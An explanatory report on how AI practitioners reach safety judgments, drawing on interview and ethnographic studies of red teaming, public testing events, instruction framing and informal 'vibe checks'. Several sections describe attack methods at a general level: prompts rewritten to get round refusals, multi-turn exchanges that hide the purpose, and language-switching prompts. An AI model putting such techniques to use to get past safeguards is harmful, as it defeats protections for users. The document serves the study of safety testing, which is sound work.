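# How AI practitioners reach safety judgments: evidence from interviews and ethnography

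## Written procedure, actual practice and how researchers study the difference

A safety judgment is a conclusion about whether an AI system is safe enough for a given step, such as release to the public. People reach it by weighing evidence, much of it from tests. Developers often write a formal evaluation procedure in advance, which sets out the tests they will run, what results count as passing and who decides. Practitioners are the engineers, evaluators, reviewers and product managers whose jobs include building or testing AI systems. How they get from the procedure to a judgment is a separate question, which researchers have studied mainly by interviewing them and, less often, by watching them work.

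In a simple procedure, testers might send a model 500 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and approve the model if less than 2% of the prompts succeed. Testers call the share that succeed the attack success rate. It is a common measure in red teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that most research on red teaming language models emphasises benchmarks and attack success rates.

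Suppose a tester gets a reply that opens with a refusal but then supplies half of the instructions. The procedure has no category for this, so she asks a colleague, and they decide to count it as a refusal. The wording still bothers her, so she tries a variant of the prompt that is not among the 500, and the model answers in full. She has to choose whether to add that result to the count, mention it in a note or leave it out. The people at the approval meeting see a figure of 1.8%, or nine prompts out of 500, and the model would have failed if one reply had been counted differently.

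### Why procedure and practice come apart

Safety researchers in fields such as aviation and medicine distinguish "work as imagined", the assumptions people hold about how a job should be done, from "work as done", how someone actually does it. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle. Every procedure is written for conditions in which the inputs are as expected and the allotted time is enough. Makers of chips and drugs come close to controlling their conditions, at considerable cost. In most other industries, conditions vary and workers have to adjust.

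The problem is worse because the people who write procedures for others usually work somewhere else, with partly outdated information and little feedback. People who plan their own day, by contrast, quickly notice when events depart from the plan, and they change one or the other. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes hospital staff who find a medication or piece of equipment unavailable, complete the task anyway and do not necessarily report the obstacle, let alone fix it. If they do not report it, whoever maintains the procedure has no reason to change it.

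Hollnagel does not treat every such departure as a violation, and Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise compare the two kinds of work without insisting that one is right and the other wrong. The tester in the example found a real failure because she stopped following the list. Hollnagel recommends learning what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits. His framework leaves open the harder question of who decides what is acceptable when the people doing the work and the people approving it disagree.

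The tester also relied partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill or understanding that a person uses but cannot fully put into words. The best-known statement of the idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins showed how important this knowledge can be by studying laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone, and the teams that got a laser working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

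Collins later pointed out that knowledge stays unspoken for different reasons. Sometimes nobody has bothered to explain it, or somebody prefers to keep it secret, and a patient questioner can recover it. Other knowledge, such as a sense of what counts as offensive, comes only from living among people who share it, and questioning can't recover it. A tester's unease about a half-refusal could be either kind, and nobody can tell which without trying to get her to explain it.

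Sociologists use "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's policy and what it does, or between what it does and what it is trying to achieve. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the first kind policy–practice decoupling. The familiar case is a company that announces a policy to satisfy outsiders and carries on as before. They argue that the second kind, a gap between means and ends, has become more common and more consequential. In this case, the organisation faithfully carries out its policy, but the link between the policy and the goal is unclear. In their account, organisations that monitor and evaluate such activities develop increasingly complicated internal structures, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals.

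A developer that promises red teaming and skips it has decoupled policy from practice. If it instead runs all 500 prompts every time, but the prompts bear little resemblance to what users will ask, it has decoupled means from ends. Researchers can learn about a skipped test from a candid insider, but staff who conscientiously run a poor test may not know that anything is wrong. If an interviewer asks only whether they follow the procedure, they will say that they do.

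### How interview studies work

The choice of interviewees limits what an interview study can find. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues wanted to interview people who make or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts for provoking harmful output. They searched Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and Papers with Code, an index of research papers and their software, and took about the top hundred results from each. After removing duplicates and work outside their scope, they had 107 candidates. They ranked these by downloads, GitHub stars and citations, invited 76 in batches from the top of the ranking, and interviewed the 22 who accepted.

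The recruitment route explains the makeup of the sample. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students, and all 22 had a background in computer science. Three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part, about one in five, compared with roughly one in three of the other invitees. A tester whose employer keeps its prompts private was unlikely to be on the recruitment list.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, reached a wider group in another way, by recruiting AI safety and ethics researchers mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They surveyed 93 and interviewed 17 about the place of research on human participants in the field. They acknowledge that those who volunteered for an interview were probably already engaged in such research, which is a common form of self-selection.

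Most studies of practitioners use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on an answer, reorder the questions or skip those that do not apply. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. A practitioner might answer a prepared question with "We check for quality", but usually describes what happened the last time a check failed, and who was in the room, only when the interviewer asks. Asking for stories about particular occasions also helps researchers study tacit knowledge. *Designing eHealth that Matters*, a guide to developing health software, recommends such storytelling alongside direct observation, because people find it hard to break a routine task into steps.

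Analysis starts from transcripts. The researcher attaches a short label, or code, to each passage that bears on the research question, such as "reuses old prompts" or "unsure what counts as harm". The researcher then records the codes and their definitions in a codebook and groups related codes into themes. In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, two researchers attended every interview, coded the first few independently, compared and merged their codebooks, and then coded the rest, going back to earlier transcripts where necessary. They finished with 47 sub-codes under 21 broader codes. Bo and colleagues based their first codebook on their research questions and revised it as new themes emerged from the interviews. A second coder guards against one reader's idiosyncrasies but not against an interviewee's inaccurate account, since both coders read the same words.

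Grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, relies even more on the material to guide the research. The researcher tries to start without a fixed hypothesis and analyses the first interviews before arranging the next. They check each new passage against the categories so far and choose whom to approach based on gaps in the emerging explanation. If three engineers at large firms attribute informal testing to time pressure, the researcher might look for someone with no deadline. Collection stops at saturation, when further interviews add nothing new to the categories. Researchers now use saturation well beyond grounded theory, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also stopped recruiting when they judged that they had reached it. Saturation shows that the researcher has heard the range of answers that this kind of participant gives, but people whom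 the recruiting missed may answer differently.

### What an observer sees

In participant observation, the researcher spends time in a setting and takes some part in its work. It is the core of ethnography, though the two are not identical. *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (Lamont and Swidler, 2014) describes the classic form as a long stay in one place, during which the ethnographer maps how local people say things are organised, watches how they use those arrangements in practice, and keeps asking about whatever remains puzzling. The method therefore includes much interviewing, with the advantage that the ethnographer can compare an explanation with the event it explains.

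The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed people who built expert systems, the leading commercial hope of AI in the 1980s. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as formal rules and applies them to new cases. To obtain the rules, a "knowledge engineer" asked a specialist how he or she reasoned and turned the answers into code. In *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that these builders counted building systems as "work" but tended to leave out much of what she watched them do all day, including the meetings and correspondence that kept a laboratory running. They did not think of these tasks as work, so they did not mention them when asked about their work.

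Forsythe then connected this habit with the systems. The builders applied the same narrow idea of work to specialists, and took a specialist's verbal account as a sufficient record of what that specialist did in practice. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper that summarises Forsythe's argument, adds that most projects relied on a single expert and treated that person's knowledge as representative of a whole field. The finished systems performed well inside a narrow domain but failed abruptly just outside it, a well-known weakness that practitioners called falling off the knowledge cliff. The builders regarded this as a technical problem, but Forsythe thought their unexamined assumptions had helped cause it, because the rules left out the ordinary background knowledge that specialists use without mentioning it.

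Her evidence is stronger for the first of these claims than for the explanation of the cliff. She could compare what the builders said about their days with what she saw, but she could not rerun a project with better-informed builders to see whether the system failed less. The technical limits of rule-based software could also have contributed to the failures. Roy makes a version of this objection, blaming the restrictive format of formal rules for much of the engineers' narrow view of knowledge. He also notes that other AI researchers of the time openly accepted that any representation of knowledge leaves something out.

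Forsythe's case is also a warning for interview research on AI testing, because the researchers work much as the builders did. They ask specialists how they reach decisions, then code the answers. The interviews can miss anything testers don't think of as testing, such as a quick message to a colleague about an odd reply, just as the builders' accounts left out meetings.

Observing practitioners directly does not guarantee an accurate account of their work. In *It's Just a Matter of Common Sense* (1999), written after a decade as an anthropologist in software design, Forsythe argues that fieldwork is harder than it looks and that untrained observers consistently overlook things an anthropologist would treat as essential. Access is a more immediate obstacle. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose interviews partly because companies often conduct red teaming under confidentiality, and academic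 projects also tend to stay private until publication. Some researchers still do fieldwork in AI laboratories. For *Pixels and Weights*, a sociology dissertation from Lund University, Engdahl followed computer-vision researchers at several sites as they developed models and constructed benchmark datasets. But most of the evidence on safety testing comes from interviews.

### Whether people do what they say

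The main objection to relying on interviews is that people misreport their own conduct. *Types of Work, an Explainer*, a quality-management blog post, calls what people say in an interview "work as disclosed" and distinguishes it from both the official version of a job and the job itself. Jerolmack and Khan (2014) argue in *Talk Is Cheap* that sociologists routinely forget this distinction. They use the term "attitudinal fallacy" for inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it.

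Two studies that Jerolmack and Khan retell show how far people's answers can differ from their behaviour. In the 1930s Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple and visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, only one of which refused them. When he asked the same businesses six months later whether they would accept a Chinese guest, only one answered yes. Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian surveyed employers about a hypothetical Black applicant with a criminal record and compared the answers with how employers treated such applicants in person. The survey answers implied that 61.7% would call the applicant back, but only 14.7% did so in the field. Behaviour was more accepting than the answers in the first study and less accepting in the second, so no general correction, such as assuming that people exaggerate their virtues, would fix both sets of answers.

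The reasons people give for their judgments may also be inaccurate. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgments and often give a plausible explanation instead. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when asked why, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, a tester who says she passed a model because the failures looked minor may be sincere but mistaken about why she passed it.

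These findings do not fully apply to AI practitioners. LaPiere's proprietors and Pager and Quillian's employers were answering questions about a hypothetical case on a charged subject, while an interviewer who studies AI testing can ask about a particular project that the person has finished. Jerolmack and Khan accept that interviews can help to reconstruct past events and practices that a researcher cannot observe. They also note that stated intentions predict some behaviour well, especially voting. They demand that researchers either present what people say as an account or produce evidence that accounts of that kind match conduct.

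Lamont and Swidler reply that the dispute over whether attitudes predict behaviour is too narrow. Interviews can reveal what an observer cannot see, such as the ideals by which people measure themselves or the obligations they bring from elsewhere. An observer at the approval meeting would see the tester stay silent about the extra prompt, but would have to ask her to learn that her last warning had delayed a launch and that she had suffered for it. Interviews also make it easier to compare people across many workplaces, whereas an ethnographer depends on the peculiarities of one. Tavory (2020), in *Interviews and Inference*, records a related reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. This partly applies here, since much of a safety judgment consists of people persuading one another in meetings and documents, but what they tell an interviewer afterwards is a different conversation.

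Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews encourage people to tell a coherent story. This is a problem for studying decisions, because people who know the outcome describe events as leading to it more clearly than they did at the time. A year after a release that went well, people will tend to describe the evidence as if it had always pointed to that result.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about something that exists outside the interviewee's memory. To limit idealised recall, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues read participants' papers and dataset descriptions before interviewing them, then asked them to explain choices visible in that work. A participant cannot easily claim to have covered many languages when the dataset is in English. The technique works best for recorded choices, because a prompt that someone tried and discarded does not appear in the dataset. Even when a choice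 is on record, Nisbett and Wilson's doubt about people's explanations of their own choices still applies.

### What a small sample can show

Even perfectly accurate accounts leave the question of numbers. Suppose that one practitioner in five has a certain habit, such as rerunning a failed test until it passes, and that a researcher interviews 17 practitioners chosen at random. Each has a probability of 0.8 of lacking the habit, so the probability that all 17 lack it is 0.8 multiplied by itself 17 times:

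0.8^17 ≈ 0.023

If one practitioner in five has a habit, 17 random interviews would miss it entirely about 2% of the time, so 17 are plenty for finding out that something fairly common exists. If only one in 20 has the habit, the chance of missing it is 0.95^17, or about 42%, and a researcher would need 59 random interviews to bring that below 5%. Reluctance to admit a habit has the same effect as rarity. If one in five has the habit but only half of those would admit to it, the chance that nobody mentions it rises from 2% to about 17%.

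Estimating how common a practice is takes far more people. Say that 12 of 19 interviewees report it, which is 63%. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson 95% interval. With p for the observed share, n for the number of interviews and z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 12/19 and n = 19 this gives 0.61 ± 0.20, or roughly 41% to 81%, so the share of practitioners who follow the practice might be less than half or as high as four-fifths.

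That range assumes a random sample, which studies of AI practitioners do not have. Researchers recruit from conferences, public datasets and personal contacts, and can interview only those who agree. If people who follow the practice were twice as likely to accept an invitation as people who do not, a true share of 46% would produce an average of 12 reports in 19 interviews. Interviewing 1,900 people recruited the same way would narrow the range but would not remove any such bias.

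Counts in interview studies are best read as descriptions of the people interviewed. When a dozen practitioners at different organisations independently describe a practice in detail, that is good evidence that it exists. Their accounts can also show how it works, what prompts it and what difficulties it creates for the people who follow it, but they cannot establish what share of the profession follows the practice.

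## Deciding what counts as harm before testing begins

The tester with 500 prompts started from a list written by someone who had already decided which harms to look for, how an imaginary user would ask for them and which replies would count as failures. She could argue about a borderline reply, but she couldn't find a harm the prompts didn't cover unless she went beyond the list, as she eventually did.

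Alvarado Garcia and colleagues asked people who make or use such lists how they decide what goes into them. Of the 22 participants, 12 had created their own red-teaming datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Most came from academia, so their answers describe public research datasets better than the private test sets of large developers.

### Search and detection

Twenty of the 22 participants treated red teaming as a search. A language model accepts any text, so testers cannot try every prompt and need a strategy for finding the ones that make the model misbehave. These participants judged their work mainly by attack success rate and by coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible requests their prompts reached. Several also considered diversity, because a thousand prompts that differ by a few words cover little more than one does. Another cared about efficiency because large experiments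 on commercial models are expensive.

The other two participants treated red teaming as the detection of bad content. One had a model question another model until it contradicted itself, and the other studied users who tried to trick a social chatbot into hate speech. Both are traditional problems in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The usual method there is to have people label examples as harmful or harmless, then measure how closely a detector's verdicts match the labels. A common score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged examples that carry the harmful label) with recall R (the share of harmful examples that the detector flags):

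F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1. A detector scores high only if it catches most of the harmful examples and raises few false alarms.

Detection needs a definition of harm at the start, because the annotators have to know what to label. Search needs a definition too, although Alvarado Garcia and colleagues describe it as less concerned with predefined answers. To calculate a success rate, somebody has to decide what counts as a success. In many of the search projects, that decision came with a borrowed dataset or a piece of grading software, where people could easily overlook it.

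### From a tester's training to a conclusion about safety

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the choice between search and detection to academic training. They associate search with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and detection with natural language processing. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. Fourteen participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, but only two took the detection view, and only two gave reinforcement learning as their area. Some of the language-processing specialists talked about coverage and diversity, as the others did. Search may have become the normal way to do red teaming, regardless of academic training.

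The evidence for the later steps is stronger, because participants could point to particular datasets. People who reused a dataset usually adopted its definition of harm too. Two participants sampled requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of 500 harmful prompts, and another started from BeaverTails, which sorts malicious questions into 14 categories. Some chose a dataset because little else existed at the time, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers that had used it. Both reasons are sensible for a researcher, but neither concerns whether the categories suit the system under test.

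Practitioners can also leave the definition of harm to software. One participant ran real conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as harmful. The dataset therefore excluded any harm that either program missed.

Participants who built datasets from scratch chose more deliberately, but their surroundings still influenced them. A team studying stigma asked people for examples and read the literature, then kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Reusing a dataset also involves ranking harms. One participant filled most of his sample with requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard test collection, because he disagreed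 with its definition of a violation. Participants rarely challenged inherited definitions in this way.

The dataset limits what can be concluded from the metric. The participant who used BeaverTails found that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prompts ask for variations on the same ten crimes. A model that refuses all 900 would have an attack success rate of no more than 10%, even if it complied with the other 100. The rate shows only how the model handled these prompts, sent in this way and graded by this method. To conclude that the model is safe, someone must also argue that the prompts represent what users will do, and the rate provides no evidence of that.

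### One chatbot, two tests

Suppose a gym chain wants to offer its members a chatbot for questions about diet and exercise, and hires two teams to test it.

| | Search team | Detection team |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Instructions for crimes, from a public benchmark | Replies that demean a member's body or encourage under-eating |
| Material | 10,000 single prompts, which software rewrites to get round refusals | 1,000 trial conversations with members, which annotators label |
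| Measure | Share of prompts that get a harmful answer | Detector's F1 against the labels, then the share of new conversations it flags |
| Limit | 1% | F1 of at least 0.75, then 1% of conversations |
| Result | 40 successes, or 0.4% | F1 of 0.80, then 450 flags in 10,000, or 4.5% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

The detection team has to check its detector before using it on the chatbot. Annotators marked 40 of the 1,000 conversations as harmful. The detector flagged 45, including 34 of those 40, so precision is 34/45, recall is 34/40 and F1 is 0.80. When the team runs the detector on 10,000 new conversations, about a quarter of the 450 flags are probably false alarms, but the remaining flags still exceed three times the limit.

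In a typical failure, a member mentions that she skipped breakfast and the chatbot praises her discipline. Twenty messages later, it is helping her plan a three-day fast. The search team could not have found this failure because its prompts are all single messages about crime.

The verdicts could also be reversed. Suppose the company retrains the chatbot to stop encouraging fasts, and the share of flagged conversations falls to 0.5%. The search team then tries sentences that switch language from phrase to phrase, a technique that one of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants recommended, and 300 of its 10,000 prompts succeed. The chatbot now passes the detection test but fails the search, where 3% of prompts succeed. Gym members do not write like that, so the problem does not appear in the trial conversations.

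Both teams did competent work, and after either round the company could truthfully announce that its chatbot had passed a safety test. The teams could have searched for encouragement to fast or labelled examples of mixed-language attacks, but nobody had asked them to do either.

### What single prompts leave out

The gym's search team sent one message at a time, which was typical. Nineteen of the 22 participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study tested only single-turn exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. The exceptions were the two who took the detection view and one who studied attacks spread over a conversation. That participant explained that a model may refuse a direct question about building a bomb but give detailed instructions after several turns that conceal the purpose. The researchers cite an experiment by Singhania and colleagues in which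 certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English. Most participants tested only single turns even though they knew that longer conversations posed a risk.

They also described harms that depend on who is asking and where. Two could not decide whether supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song violated copyright and therefore counted as a successful attack. Another researcher struggled to classify prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the one he worked in. Another asked a model whether long use of a mobile phone would damage his eyesight. It answered in English that he would inevitably ruin his vision, but in Chinese that he should not worry and could carry on.

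Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that participants tended to overlook the context of use and rarely asked who would be at risk. Participants assessed harm to a generic user, without considering groups such as teenagers or older people. None had worked on red teaming with experts outside computer science, although one pointed out that only a professional could tell whether a recipe for poison gas was accurate.

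The researchers work in human-computer interaction, a field that specialises in the context and users they find missing, and two of them study online risks to young people. This background, which they disclose, may have affected what they noticed. Someone who publishes a dataset for testing any language model also has no particular context to build in. One participant who tested models for specific applications did start from the context. He first asked whether the client was an insurer or a customer-service agent, then chose data accordingly. A company about to release a product also knows the context, so if it relies on a general dataset, it ignores information it already has.

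### Human and machine graders

Grading the replies introduces a second definition of harm. One participant had run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Most projects relied at least partly on software for grading. The simplest software looks for harmful words, while a more elaborate method uses another language model to judge whether the attack succeeded. One participant used both, along with a grader of his own, hoping that their errors would offset one another.

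The choice of grader can change the result even when the chatbot stays the same. If the chatbot answers a question about bombs with fictional instructions, a keyword program may record a successful attack, while a chemist would see nothing usable. Participants also complained to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that model graders gave different scores to the same prompt on different occasions. One warned that researchers adopt model graders without checking whether they suit the task. A laboratory can also lose access to the model it needs. OpenAI cut off one participant's group because the group's red teaming had generated harmful content, which broke the terms of use.

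Most participants trusted human judgment more, and eight included some human grading or inspection. Few had specific criteria for choosing the graders, and those who considered human grading the most reliable part of the process had often given little thought to who did it. Some asked students or collaborators, one hired anonymous workers online and worried that they would rush, and another described his graders as well-educated people with graduate degrees and good English. Such graders might easily miss an insult that is obvious to the people it targets.

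### Who defines a problem at public events

Some organisers try to widen the definition of harm by inviting the public to test models. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, February 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society, draws on participant observation at three such events and on interviews conducted between August 2023 and May 2024 with 26 practitioners and event participants. The researchers found interviewees through their own networks and through earlier interviewees. Their partner organisation, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, had helped to host one of the events, which gave them good access but also a stake in how the event was perceived.

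That event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a large computer security conference. The organisers gave participants 21 categories of failure in advance, including factual errors and bias, and scored their attempts as a competition. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other specialists to compare five models' answers to the same questions about voting and rate them for bias, accuracy, completeness and harmfulness. In both cases, the organisers chose the categories and participants decided what belonged in each.

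Participants had more room to raise their own concerns at an event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, the following month. The event combined red teaming with practical uses of AI in Black life, such as planning a business launch. One participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir, and the model could not answer. A tester looking for dangerous instructions would probably not record that as a failure.

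Practitioners disagreed about how much guidance organisers should give testers on what counts as harm. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had told paid online workers to make its AI behave badly and to use their own judgment about what was harmful. An industry practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Pravin defended that approach, arguing that workers who apply a developer's definition must set aside their own values. Another, whom they call Paras, found a list of harms useful for checking for known problems. He had also noticed that testers fall back on a list even when organisers encourage them to look beyond it, and then report more examples of the same categories.

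Leaving the definition to participants also causes problems. Some of Anthropic's workers, who could earn more by finishing faster, reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, changing the group and the term's first letter each time. An expert in AI governance objected that organisers were recruiting people with no training in testing and treating their results as valid. Untrained participants can still recognise failures that specialists miss, as the Oscarville question shows, but someone has to separate those failures from results produced by shortcuts such as the template.

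The organisers at DEF CON released a public dataset of conversations that had elicited harmful content. Singh and colleagues do not follow individual submissions through the sorting, so their study cannot show which complaints the organisers rejected or why. Their interviews reveal more about what happens to findings inside companies. Paras explained that one strange output is not enough to justify a policy, so colleagues look for more examples and check whether the pattern resembles a harm they already recognise. If it does, they can treat it as harmful straight away. Otherwise they have to agree on a new label, which he described as an excruciatingly slow process. It is therefore harder to get an unfamiliar harm into the next round of tests than another instance of a familiar one.

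Contract red teamers usually sign confidentiality agreements. Some chose not to tell the client about a safety problem because they worried the agreement might later prevent them from discussing it publicly. Those who did report problems rarely learned what the developer had done about them.

### How instructions steer testers

Paras's remark about lists suggests that the wording of a task affects what testers find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, through a review of earlier work and a separate set of simulations.

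The review covered 228 works on red teaming, of which 38 described exercises with human testers and 190 described automated methods. Red-teaming instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. They ranged in length from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some listed categories of harm with criteria for each, while others never explained what would count as harmful. Two teams could test the same system for the same class of harm with instructions that had almost nothing in common. The review covers only what authors chose to publish, and some reports mentioned red teaming without describing the instructions.

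Feffer and colleagues ran their simulations with language models in place of human testers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with people and had a language model rewrite each one to target physical harm, psychological harm or harm to a person's autonomy. Each version named the harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version said only "physical harm", the middle one said "loss of life", and the narrowest added step-by-step instructions for making the poison ricin. This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 sets of instructions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them automatically, and the researchers tried the refined prompts on five models. Another model graded the replies. After the researchers excluded faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained.

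The attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

Narrower instructions made attacks less successful for autonomy and physical harm, but the narrowest instructions worked best for psychological harm. On one well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with the broad instructions and about 5% with either narrower version. Feffer and colleagues suggest that explicitly mentioning something like ricin triggers a refusal, while vaguer instructions lead the attacker to requests that get past the model's defences.

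They also estimated how much the subject of the instructions affected the success rate, compared with the model under test. A typical difference between the three kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, and one between the five models changed them by 1.31. These factors would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%. Three kinds of harm and five models are very few for estimating typical differences, but the comparison shows that the effect of changing the subject of the instructions can be mistaken for a change in safety.

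The findings on wording are weaker. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they did not. The researchers deliberately varied the harm and its level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which differed in many other ways. Those other differences could have produced the gaps.

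The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the simulations with a frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target. The experiments are strong evidence that instructions steer automated red teaming. The evidence about human testers is still mostly accounts like Paras's. People may ignore instructions, ask the organiser to explain them or get bored, and a simulation that gives the instructions to a language model cannot measure any of that.

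### Fixed definitions and open-ended search

The main argument for defining harm in advance is that it makes results comparable. If a developer tests this year's model and last year's with the same prompts, criteria and grader, a fall in the success rate probably reflects a change in the model. If the instructions also changed, nobody can tell which change caused the fall. Feffer and colleagues call a success rate uninterpretable without the instructions that produced it. A fixed list also lets another team repeat the test, and it prevents testers from neglecting a known harm because they find another more interesting. A participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, who was assessing models against the European Union's AI Act, set out 22 categories before starting to make the assessment systematic.

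Deciding what counts as harm before testing works best for harms that people define in the same way. Singh and colleagues contrast leaking private information, which almost everyone recognises as a failure, with unfairness, on which people disagree about both the definition and the seriousness. Using one set definition of unfairness makes the scores repeatable, but repeating the test gives people who reject that definition no more reason to accept the scores.

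Open-ended search can reveal harms that nobody thought to list beforehand. Another participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study collected users' real attempts to manipulate a chatbot and derived six types of risk from them. The weakness of this method is that a different researcher might have formed five groups or nine, and would have classified some conversations differently. Even a broad search remains incomplete, because users keep inventing new attacks.

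The simulations do not show which approach finds more distinct problems. Broad instructions produced a higher success rate for two of the three kinds of harm, but that rate only measures how often attacks work. Given the same number of attempts, two hundred successful requests for the same thing would score higher than ten that each exposed a different problem, even though the ten would be more useful to someone looking for unknown harms.

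Testers can combine the approaches by searching openly first, then writing criteria for what they find and measuring it repeatedly. Paras said his company works in roughly this order. He compared red teaming to a rapid COVID-19 test, in which a positive result probably means you have the disease but a negative one does not mean you are well. In his account, evidence that a system is safe has to come from the measurement that follows. But a company cannot measure everything at once, and he told Singh and colleagues that putting one harm first delays measuring and fixing the others. Setting that order is therefore another decision about what counts, made among harms that testers have already found.

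## Informal testing, intuition and the move to explicit criteria

Open search depends on someone noticing that a reply is wrong before anyone has written a criterion for it. The tester with 500 prompts did this when the wording of a half-refusal bothered her. Practitioners who work this way often say they go by feel. Many call this a vibe check, meaning an informal, unscripted trial of a model that ends in an overall impression.

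In informal testing, a practitioner types a few requests that users might plausibly send and reads the replies. If a reply seems odd, the practitioner tries a variation to find out whether it was a fluke. Eventually the practitioner stops and forms an opinion, such as that the new version is ready to show to users or that something about its tone is off. The practitioner doesn't choose the requests in advance and may not be able to say which reply led to that opinion.

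### What product teams describe

For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate products that use language models. They recruited participants through professional networks, social media and industry conferences, and spoke to each for 45 to 60 minutes between February and May 2025. The group included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and two people in marketing, at organisations of fewer than five to more than 500 people. Most did not train their own models but used existing ones, which they accessed over the internet and steered with prompts.

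They therefore judged whole products, including the instructions, the screen design and any search of company documents. Most of their questions concerned quality, such as whether a chatbot had cited the right file or whether a story was engaging. Safety was part of quality, and for some products a large part. A participant who worked on software that summarises clinical conversations pointed out that one wrong word could negate an entire report. But a practitioner could have a feel for good dialogue without having one for dangerous advice.

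The interviews yielded ten activities:

| Kind of work | Activity | Participants who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Vibe checks | 12 |
| Testing | Collecting feedback from users | 17 |
| Testing | Working with experts in the subject | 15 |
| Testing | Running automated tests | 13 |
| Designing tests | Working out which qualities to assess | 14 |
| Designing tests | Choosing metrics | 14 |
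| Designing tests | Turning ad hoc methods into reusable ones | 11 |
| Organisational work | Agreeing on what to evaluate | 13 |
| Organisational work | Documenting and sharing methods | 6 |
| Organisational work | Arguing for time and money | 10 |

The twelve participants who described vibe checks began their evaluations with them. One called the checks irreplaceable, and another considered them the most important evaluation of all. Participants thought less highly of automated tests, and one found standard benchmarks nearly useless for his purposes. Most of the twelve struggled to explain what a vibe check involved and used phrases such as "gut feeling", and only three could describe what they did with any clarity.

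A data scientist at a large company showed his team an imperfect prototype so that they would see its errors and immediately start thinking about how to prevent them. Another data scientist, who worked on tools for law enforcement, used informal checks to plan a more formal test. He first typed prompts by hand to learn what to look for in the replies. He then used his impressions to decide what to show users, generated many more replies with different prompts, models and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

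Van der Maden and colleagues attribute the vague descriptions of vibe checks to tacit knowledge. But the interviewer had many other subjects to cover, so more patient questioning might have drawn out clearer accounts.

### A designer's spreadsheet

A designer at a company of fewer than five people was developing a creative writing assistant. To choose between prompts, she ran the same kind of prompt for different fictional characters and recorded the results in what she called a gigantic spreadsheet. She considered whether each line, spoken aloud, would sound like a real person and like the character she could hear in her head. Then she gave it a mark, out of ten as she recalled, and looked at which prompt was doing best. She still told van der Maden and colleagues that the result was ultimately based on vibes.

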